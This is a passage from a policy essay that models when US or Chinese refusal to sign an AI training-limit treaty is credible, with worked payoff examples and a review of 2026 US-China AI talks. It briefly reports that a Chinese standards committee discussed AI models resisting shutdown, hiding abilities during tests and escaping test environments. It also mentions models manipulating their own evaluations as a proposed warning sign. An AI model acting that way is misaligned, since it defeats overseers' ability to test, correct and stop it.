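The political system seems to affect how a refusal ends more than how long it lasts. Gorbachev and Putin could each reverse their country's position, and officials who had objected went along. American refusals can outlast presidents who want to end them. Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden all supported the test ban treaty, but the United States has still not ratified it. A Chinese refusal to join an AI agreement might therefore end with little warning, while an American one could continue after the president changed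 his mind.

These cases are famous ones, and there are too few of them to give a probability. Still, the refusals lasted long enough to make waiting risky. The shortest, Russia's, lasted three and a half years. If training methods improved over that time at the rate the MIRI drafters use, a limit of 10^24 operations would by the end permit models as capable as those that needed nearly 5 × 10^25 when the refusal began.

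## How to judge whether a threat not to sign is credible

Russia and India each spent years raising objections to a treaty. Russia held out against the Kyoto Protocol until Europe made it an offer, while India held out against the nuclear test ban because it wanted to test weapons. A negotiator who misread Russia might have given up on a country that was willing to join, and one who misread India could have kept making concessions that would not have persuaded it to sign.

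### Four positions that outsiders confuse

A government's refusal is settled if no terms acceptable to the other states would persuade it to join. India's rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to this, since joining would require it to give up its nuclear weapons. A refusal is a bargaining threat when the government would accept the present terms if it had to, but is holding out for better ones.

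A state that signs but does not ratify may have changed its mind, or its leader may want the treaty but lack the votes. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot deliver because ratification failed. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. Putnam warns that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, because a negotiator who has changed his mind can blame his legislature.

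A state may also sign intending to cheat, to gain from the other parties' restraint while secretly continuing the banned work. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a state has little reason to dispute the treaty's limits and would probably argue hardest about inspections. Arguing hard about inspections is only weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest government with military secrets to protect would do the same.

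Each position calls for a different response. Better terms can win over a government that is bargaining, but not one that has firmly decided to refuse. A leader who lacks votes needs terms that the legislature will accept. If a state plans to cheat, the other parties need reliable inspections.

### When refusing pays better than joining

A threat not to sign is credible if carrying it out would leave the government better off than joining, once the other states have responded. What a state gets by refusing, given that response, is its outside option. For an AI agreement, the threat is credible if

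G − S − D > J.

G is what the government expects to gain by continuing to develop AI while the parties stop. S is the cost of sanctions and of lost access to chips and markets. D is the added danger from the government's own programme, and J is the value of joining. All four must be the government's own estimates. An analyst who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous will wrongly dismiss a threat if he uses his own estimate of D instead of the government's.

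The following numbers are invented. Continuing alone is worth 60 to the government. Full sanctions would lower that value by 50, but the government sees only a 30% chance that the parties would impose them, so S is 15. It believes its programme adds two percentage points to the chance that a superintelligence escapes control, an outcome it scores at −1,000, so D is 20. Joining is worth 30 if its rival complies and −70 if the rival cheats. The government puts the chance of compliance at 80%, so J is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70, or 10.

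Refusing is therefore worth 25 (60 − 15 − 20) and joining is worth 10, so the threat is credible. The table gives the value at which each estimate would make the threat no longer credible if the others stayed the same.

| The government's estimate | Starting value | The threat stops being credible |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from continuing alone | 60 | Below 45 |
| Chance that the parties impose full sanctions | 30% | Above 60% |
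| Added chance of losing control | 2 points | Above 3.5 points |
| Chance that the rival complies | 80% | Above 95% |

A change in the government's estimate of danger would end its refusal soonest, because it scores a loss of control as a disaster. An increase of only 1.5 percentage points would be enough. If the government expected to recover from a loss of control and scored it at −200, it would keep refusing until the added chance of one passed 17.5 percentage points.

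Several modest changes can also combine to make signing the better choice for the government. Suppose the chance of sanctions rises to 45%, the added danger to 2.5 points and the chance of compliance to 85%. None of these changes would be enough alone, but together they reduce the value of refusing to 12.5 and raise the value of joining to 15.

The rival's compliance matters because a state that stops while its rival continues in secret may lose the race. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the better choice. In the example, better inspections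 would raise J, and the government might drop its threat without any concession on the limits.

The sanctions estimate depends on the parties' own threat to punish the holdout. Countries that sell chips to the holdout, or rely on it for minerals, would lose by imposing sanctions, so an analyst should apply the same inequality to them before assuming that they would carry out the threat.

### When one refusal ends the agreement

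The example so far assumes that the other parties would keep their agreement if one state refused to sign. That may be realistic when the state is a middle-sized country. But the MIRI draft depends on both the United States and China, and if either refused, the other would probably not stop alone.

The government must then compare joining with an unrestrained race. It would face no sanctions in a race, because there would be no agreement to enforce. But its expected gain would be smaller, since its rivals would be racing too, and the danger would be greater with several states in a hurry. Suppose the gain falls from 60 to 20 and the added chance of losing control rises from two percentage points to six. Refusing is now worth 20 − 60, or −40, while joining is still worth 10. The government's threat was credible when others would go ahead without it, but now it should sign. It would prefer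 a race only if it thought racing added less than one percentage point to the chance of losing control.

A state in this position may still bluff, because its refusal would do the others so much harm. Suppose they would lose 50 units of value if the agreement collapsed, and they see a 10% chance that the state means what it says. They should then be willing to concede up to 5 units to remove the risk. They can threaten to abandon the agreement if the state stays out, but if they would prefer a smaller agreement to none, the state can refuse and expect them to continue without it. If the treaty required that state's ratification to enter into force, the agreement would collapse automatically if it refused. However, a similar requirement has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force for thirty years.

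### Leaders who cannot get approval at home

Some refusals are credible even though the leader would like to sign. Putnam describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at the other, and a deal has to succeed at both. The win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary domestic approval.

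Suppose countries A and B are negotiating a ceiling on training runs. A's legislature would reject any ceiling above 10^26 operations, and B's would reject any below 10^24. Both could ratify anything in between. If B's legislature hardens and insists on at least 10^25, the range shrinks to between 10^25 and 10^26, and B's negotiator gets a higher ceiling than he might have otherwise. If it then insists on 10^27, no ceiling can pass in both countries. A narrower win-set, meaning the range of deals a country's legislature would ratify, therefore strengthens that country's negotiator only while it still overlaps with the other country's.

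American negotiators have openly used the need for Senate approval in bargaining. During the talks on handing over the Panama Canal, the secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was accurate, and the Senate approved the canal treaties in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than needed. But negotiators also exaggerate their domestic constraints. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaints about such constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

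The size of a win-set depends partly on how much the people whose approval the leader needs would lose if negotiations failed. If they would lose little, they can reject most of the agreements the leader might bring them. Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements, and to drive harder bargains in the ones they do make. A legislature that sees no danger in having no AI agreement will accept very few versions of one.

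Autocratic governments also face domestic limits on which treaties they can ratify. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a treaty that limited the navy. These limits are hard for outsiders to verify because they cannot count votes in a closed system. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, even though the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling public opinion. A foreign negotiator should check whether state media encouraged nationalist anger before accepting it as a constraint.

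Street protests are better evidence than statements. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the decision to allow or stop anti-foreign protests is informative because an authoritarian government takes a risk by allowing them and harms itself by suppressing them. This would help an analyst of AI talks only if people in China took to the streets over AI.

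*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's framework. Days before the 1968 American presidential election, South Vietnam refused to attend the talks, after an intermediary for Richard Nixon's campaign had encouraged its leaders to hold out. Their decision depended partly on who would govern the United States. A government could likewise turn down an AI agreement with one American president because it expects better terms from the next.

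### Commitment and the price of backing down

A negotiator can also make a threat credible by removing his own ability to retreat. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. If both drivers do this, they crash. Schelling recognised this danger and warned that a negotiator may commit himself to a position the other side cannot accept.

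The nearest equivalent for an AI agreement would be a statute forbidding the government to sign. In the United States that would be a strong commitment, because a president could not repeal the statute alone. A party-state would gain less from one, since the leaders who ordered the law could have it repealed within weeks. It would have to commit itself in ways that are expensive to undo, for example by building chip factories that would not be worth building under a cap.

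A leader can also commit by making the threat in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can attack, escalate or give way at any point. A leader who gives way after a public threat or promise suffers a political penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation continues. Leaders who would be badly hurt by this penalty will avoid bluffing, so other states can learn something about their intentions from a public threat. The threat may also make backing down too damaging for a leader who did not at first intend to carry it out.

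If A is the audience cost of signing after a vow to refuse, the earlier condition for a credible threat becomes G − S − D > J − A. Suppose the government now thinks its programme adds four percentage points to the danger. Refusing is then worth 60 − 15 − 40, or 5, which is less than the 10 from joining, so the threat isn't credible without a vow. A vow makes it credible if the audience cost is above 5, because joining is then worth less than refusing.

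### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

Experiments suggest that leaders lose public approval when they make a threat and don't carry it out. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published experiments in which American adults read about a country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat.

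Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated the experiment with 3,261 people in China. An empty verbal threat raised disapproval of the government by 12 points. In a further survey about a UN peacekeeping operation, respondents also disapproved when China abandoned a commitment, mainly because they thought it would damage the country's reputation. A peacekeeping commitment is closer to a treaty than an invasion is. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population.

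Disapproval in China matters less if nobody can act on it. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argues that an autocrat faces audience costs under three conditions: other members of the elite can work together to remove him, they dislike seeing him back down, and foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after winning the support of the secret police, which he did not control. A dictator who runs the security services himself and appoints everyone around him has much less to fear from other members of the elite.

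Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat responded with military action. Holding other factors constant, she estimated that targets resisted about 27% of the time when the threat came from a stable democracy or a single-party state, 44% when it came from a new democracy, and 48% when it came from a personal dictatorship. These estimates fit her theory, since targets should resist less when they believe a threat. But she could not observe audience costs directly, and single-party states may have had other advantages.

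Historical cases give the theory of audience costs much less support. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for these costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided clear ultimatums and kept room to retreat. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement, and the paper found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies also understood audience costs differently than the theory assumes.

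Both findings can be true. The experiments describe a leader who makes an explicit threat and then backs down. Leaders seldom do this in real crises, perhaps because they expect the reaction that Tomz measured. However, Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs played a minor role in a few cases where the public was already hawkish.

Leaders who want to avoid being held to a threat usually keep it vague. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about its territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out. Approval also rose when propaganda presented restraint now as a path to success later, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for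 students of politics. Chinese leaders can therefore gain from tough talk without committing themselves, and can use propaganda to prepare the public for a compromise.

All this research concerns threats of force or promises of help. A leader who vows to reject an AI treaty can back down more easily, because he can say that the terms improved or call the document an accord rather than a treaty. An analyst should therefore set A close to zero unless the leader made a specific vow, repeated it, and depends on people who already opposed the agreement.

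### Signs an analyst can observe

| Sign | Suggests a settled refusal | Suggests bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Costly preparation | The state spends heavily on projects that the agreement would make useless | It delays that spending or drafts laws it would need as a party |
| Consistency across officials | Ministries, armed forces and negotiators give the same reason for years | Officials contradict each other, or their reasons keep changing |
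| Named conditions | It names none, or only conditions that nobody can meet | It names specific conditions that others could meet |
| Behaviour in earlier talks | It turned down generous offers and accepted the consequences | It dropped "final" demands near the deadline |

Preparation is the best of these signs because it costs money, but spending is informative only if it would be wasted if the state joined. A country under export controls has reason to build its own chip industry whether or not it plans to sign. A new data centre is also ambiguous, because the MIRI draft would still let its owner run existing models there. A large research programme on training methods that the draft would ban is stronger evidence. Preparation to join is just as informative. For example, China's early rules on controlled chemicals were a good sign that it would ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

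Agreement among officials is less informative in a party-state, where they are expected to repeat the leadership's position. An analyst can learn more from open disagreement there, because it suggests that the leaders are undecided or want foreigners to think they are. The arguments between Russian ministries over Kyoto were a similar sign.

If a government sets a new condition for signing as soon as the other states meet its last one, it has probably decided not to sign, or it has learned that refusing wins concessions. Negotiators can test whether a government is bargaining by offering to meet a condition in exchange for a signature on a fixed date. A government that is bargaining has a reason to accept, while one that has decided not to sign will look for a way out of the offer.

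Earlier talks show whether a government sticks to positions it has called final. China compromised over how the test ban treaty's council would approve inspections, which is evidence that it will bargain over voting rules, though not necessarily over limits on technology it considers vital.

An analyst can combine the signs with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose the chance that a refusal is settled starts at 50%. If heavy preparation appears in 60% of settled refusals and 30% of bargaining threats (again invented figures), observing it raises the chance to about 67%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 80%, but only if the two were independent, and they often aren't. For example, one order from a leader can produce both a consistent message and a list of conditions, and an analyst who counts them separately will be too confident.

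### Common errors

Analysts often mistake a leader's rhetoric for the government's policy. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed under American pressure to spend more to stimulate the economy. In public he seemed reluctant to the end. Putnam reports that only Schmidt's closest advisers suspected that he privately wanted the policy and needed foreign pressure to get it past his finance ministry, his coalition partners and the central bank. An observer who relied on Schmidt's speeches would have predicted that the negotiations would fail.

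State propaganda is even harder to interpret, because it may serve several purposes at once. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* examines whether governments publicise international crises to mobilise people, threaten foreigners, distract the public or calm it down. It argues that analysts of China have often wrongly treated compatible explanations as rivals. A campaign in the Chinese press against an AI treaty might be aimed at foreign negotiators, or at reassuring Chinese companies while officials prepared to sign.

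Another error is to treat a state as one mind. Putnam suggests saying "they" rather than "it" when "the state" means its central decision-makers. In 1978 Japan's trade ministry wanted the economic stimulus the Americans were demanding, but its finance ministry resisted. American officials sometimes invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. The same caution applies to American policy on China. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, question the common belief that Americans have agreed for about a decade on treating China as a threat.

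A divided legislature can make an agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45% of legislators would accept only a training cap, 45% would accept only chip tracking, and 10% would accept either. Each version could then pass with 55%. If 90% would accept only the cap, the legislature would be more united, but its negotiator could offer only one deal.

Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that the other side always cheats. In the worked example, that assumption cuts the value of joining from 10 to −70, so almost any refusal looks sensible. In practice, states sometimes keep promises they could break. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the Bonn deal more than six months before President Carter acted on his promise to free American oil prices. He could have done nothing once they had acted, but he kept his word because breaking it would have hurt him at home and abroad.

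The assumption also leads governments to mistake weakness for bad faith. If the Senate rejected an AI treaty that a president had sincerely negotiated, officials in Beijing might conclude that he had never meant to join. If a Chinese province hid a data centre from its own government, officials in Washington might conclude that Beijing had ordered it. Either government might then resume training in response to a betrayal the other side's leaders had not intended.

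## The test applied to Washington and Beijing in late 2026

No government has offered the United States or China a restrictive agreement on AI, so neither has formally refused one. An analyst has to infer how they would respond to one from their responses to much weaker texts, their 2026 arrangements with each other, and their leaders' statements about the race between them.

### What each government has turned down

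| Date | Text or arrangement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Signed | Signed |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on AI | Refused | Signed |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
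| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Announced it in an interview | Had published no matching pledge by late November |

None of these texts limits the training of AI models, and none is legally binding. A government could therefore sign all of them and still reject a cap.

The Paris statement called for AI that is open, inclusive and sustainable. About 60 governments and organisations signed it, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain might therefore sign a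 stricter text, but the United States would object to it more strongly.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, a body that can publish reports but cannot regulate anyone. Yet the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. His administration therefore objects to international checks on American AI, but not to all international checks.

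The military declarations are more informative about China. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul blueprint in September 2024. China did not, although it had endorsed a vaguer text the year before. The blueprint included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi accepted that principle in a meeting with President Biden, so China probably objected to something else in the text or to the forum. At the next conference, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration. China again declined, as did the United States, which had changed presidents since Seoul.

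### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit, the two governments created a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term to mean AI in general, and promised the next exchange by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised that the next exchange would take place in November.

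The two governments left most of the channel's workings undecided. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the channel was at first only an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

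VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted specialists on what the channel would need to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

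On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue's agenda in a speech in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later his government tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips, including chips they rent abroad.

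Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told leaders at the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

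Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. The second is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which might cover only the order to start a war. VOA, which the US government funds, reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Both governments had included the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in their accounts of that year's meeting.

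Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The word "involvement" is also weak, because it covers an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Liao also said that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents.

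By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange. If so, the dialogue's published results are a repeated principle and an unwritten understanding. They do not include a testing method, a definition of an incident or a list of technical contacts.

### How far ahead the United States is

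The size of the American lead matters because each government's willingness to stop depends on whether it expects to win. In September Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who handled AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, puts it at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Finke assumes about seven months, which agrees with Epoch AI's calculation that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

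Epoch AI counts the months between an American model reaching a given score on a combined index of tests and a Chinese model matching it. The comparison covers only published models, so the real gap may be larger if American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese ones do. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests, or train it on a stronger rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Such a model could match the rival's score while being less capable. Both problems would make the American lead look too small, which gives Trump's higher figure some support, but he offered no source for it.

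A lead measured in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability widens. McGuire writes that AI models, which he regards as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is two doublings, which makes the leader's models four times as capable. An 18-month lead makes them about 23 times as capable, and a 24-month lead 64 times. No agreed unit of capability exists, so these multiples only roughly indicate how much he expects a longer lead to matter.

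Estimates of China's AI computing power differ mainly because they measure different things. McGuire says China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of under 4% compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while ChinaTalk's estimate of about an eighth of the world total covers the chips that Chinese companies use. China's low production limits how fast its computing power could grow if foreign supply stopped, but the models it can train today depend on the chips it already uses.

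A Chinese refusal would still be dangerous even though China has only an eighth of the world's chips, since a thousandth of the world's chips could reach the computing threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training within a day. China's chip shortage keeps it behind the United States, but China could still exceed the limits in the strictest drafts.

### The argument for pressure first

McGuire argues that Beijing would neither accept nor keep serious limits on AI under present conditions. He agrees that both countries want to stop a terrorist from using AI to build a biological weapon. But he thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States and believe they can close the eight-month gap. Any serious limit would stop them from closing it.

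McGuire's best evidence comes from his time in government. The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions.

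McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could relax its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it cooperates. It could wait for a disaster. Or it could close the loopholes in its controls and widen its lead to 18 or 24 months. McGuire recommends the third. He argues that China would then see American AI as a serious threat and would want limits on it, even if that meant accepting limits on its own, and that China would comply because it would expect superior American systems to detect cheating. Meanwhile, he would keep talking to China, but only about safety.

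Part of this is hard to dispute. A government seldom gives up a race it expects to win, and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years. In July 2024, China also suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It might suspend talks on AI over an unrelated dispute too.

The history of arms control gives less support to the claim that a wider lead produces an agreement. The Soviet Union accepted limits on long-range missiles only after catching up in numbers, and China signed the nuclear test ban only after it finished testing. A weaker state may respond to a growing gap by working harder to close it.

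McGuire says that talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that Chinese leaders have never had a comparable fright. Both claims need qualifying. In 1959 both governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' bases. In 1969 China fought the Soviet Union on their border, and that October its leaders left Beijing because they feared a nuclear strike. They responded by seeking better relations with the United States rather than arms control.

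The pressure of a wider American lead, which makes Beijing more willing to sign, could make Washington less willing. McGuire does not discuss this effect. In the earlier example with invented scores, a leader with an 80% chance of winning a controllable race should sign if it puts the risk of losing control above 3.8%. If its chance of winning rises to 95%, the controllable race is worth 90 to it instead of 60, and it should sign only if it puts the risk above about 6.4%. An agreement that preserved a larger lead might also be worth more, but even if its value doubled from 20 to 40, the threshold would still rise to about 4.6%.

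American officials already reason this way. In September, according to CBS News, Trump said of the talks, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." McGuire wants the lead in order to reach an agreement, but Trump treats it as a reason the United States doesn't need one.

The new restrictions of 16 November are a partial trial of McGuire's plan. The Institute for Progress estimates that cutting China off completely from foreign data centres would remove up to a quarter of its computing. Withholding chips, the other main measure, is weaker than McGuire suggests, because Washington gains little by denying China chips it has decided not to buy. The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chip they may buy, as they tried to build their own supply. However, Bessent also thought Chinese chipmakers were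 probably many years behind.

China can retaliate as well. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was suspended only until late November. This leverage worked in November 2025, when Washington suspended a new export-control rule for a year in a deal under which China suspended new controls on rare earths. A pressure campaign that takes two years to produce a treaty has to last through several such disputes.

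After the Washington summit, McGuire said its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA. He thought the dialogue could still help each government understand the risks. Events up to late November fit that forecast, but they also fit the simpler explanation that neither leader had asked the other for more.

### What China's statements support

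MIRI, whose researchers wrote the most detailed draft treaty, sees more promise in Beijing's position. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists and concludes that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage.

The statements come from senior Chinese officials. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must keep improving measures to prevent a loss of control, and he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

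The most useful evidence comes from TC260, the Chinese committee that sets standards for cybersecurity and AI. In September 2026 it wrote in an official document that AI showed a self-accelerating trend towards improving itself, and that this might exceed people's ability to predict and control it. This is the central worry behind the draft treaties. MIRI reports that the committee also covered models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities during tests and break out of their test environments. A technical body has less reason than a diplomat to flatter foreigners, and companies have to take its documents seriously.

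The scientists cited in the memo are weaker evidence about the government. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and has warned that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in computer science, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. The state tolerates these views and gives both men positions in its AI safety network, but nothing in the memo suggests that either can commit it to anything.

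None of the official statements that MIRI collects offers to cap or slow the training of AI. China's domestic policy promotes faster development and use of AI. Its 2017 plan set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and a State Council plan of August 2025 set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. An official who calls for "control" may mean tests and registration, which China already requires for many public AI services, and may see no conflict between these and faster AI development.

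China's main institutional proposal would not restrain development either. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and keep AI from becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal does not include inspectors or a limit on training. It would give China influence among developing countries, which is reason enough to propose it whatever Beijing thinks about superintelligence.

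The proposal also fits badly with the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would govern alone. Beijing might accept a privileged position, as it did when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would then have to explain to the countries it has courted why they had no vote.

Together, these statements show that China is willing to talk and that its officials understand the danger, but they give little indication of what China would give up. McGuire's evidence from Geneva covers only what Chinese diplomats said at one meeting in 2024, before TC260's warning and Xi's speech in Shanghai.

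### Whether Washington is the larger obstacle

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of how ControlAI's plan would work in China, suggests that the United States and its leading companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. The record since 2025 strongly supports this. The United States has refused non-binding texts, and its president has told reporters that it is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. It also has most of the world's AI computing power, and its companies build the most capable models. A cap would restrict American companies first, and China cannot impose it on them.

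China also has reason to doubt an American promise. In the earlier example of presidential turnover, the United States had a 64% chance of still complying at the end of the next president's term. Under the previous section's payoffs, joining would be worth 30 to China if the United States complied and −70 if it cheated. At 64%, the value of joining falls from 10 to −6. An open withdrawal would harm China much less than secret cheating, because China would have a year's notice and could restart its own projects. If the payoff from a withdrawal were −20 instead of −70, joining would be worth 12. So Beijing could rationally sign with an unreliable partner if it trusted that partner to leave openly.

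The case against Washington is incomplete, though, because China gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley and Paris texts, neither of which restrains a Chinese company. American refusals look worse partly because this administration rejects vague statements that other governments sign and then ignore. A fair comparison would require seeing how each government responds to an offer of real limits, which neither has made to the other.

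Yang blames both leaders, and thinks their critics are also using the wrong analogy. The hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis connected two capitals that controlled all the relevant weapons, whereas AI spreads between companies and users more like a disease. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. A telephone line between Bessent and He would not reach the people running those models. This is a good objection to the incident channel, but it applies less to a training cap, because very large training runs still need buildings full of chips in known places.

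Wagman thinks the two governments could make a pact without trusting each other if they stop arguing about speed. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own evaluations, or unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

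A promise to pause if warning signs appear suits governments that disagree about the danger. If a pause would mean a loss of 50 units, a government that sees a 10% chance of the warning signs appearing expects to lose 5 by making the promise, while a permanent cap would lose it the full 50. The weakness is that the government has to keep its promise when its AI is advancing fastest and the temptation to continue is greatest.

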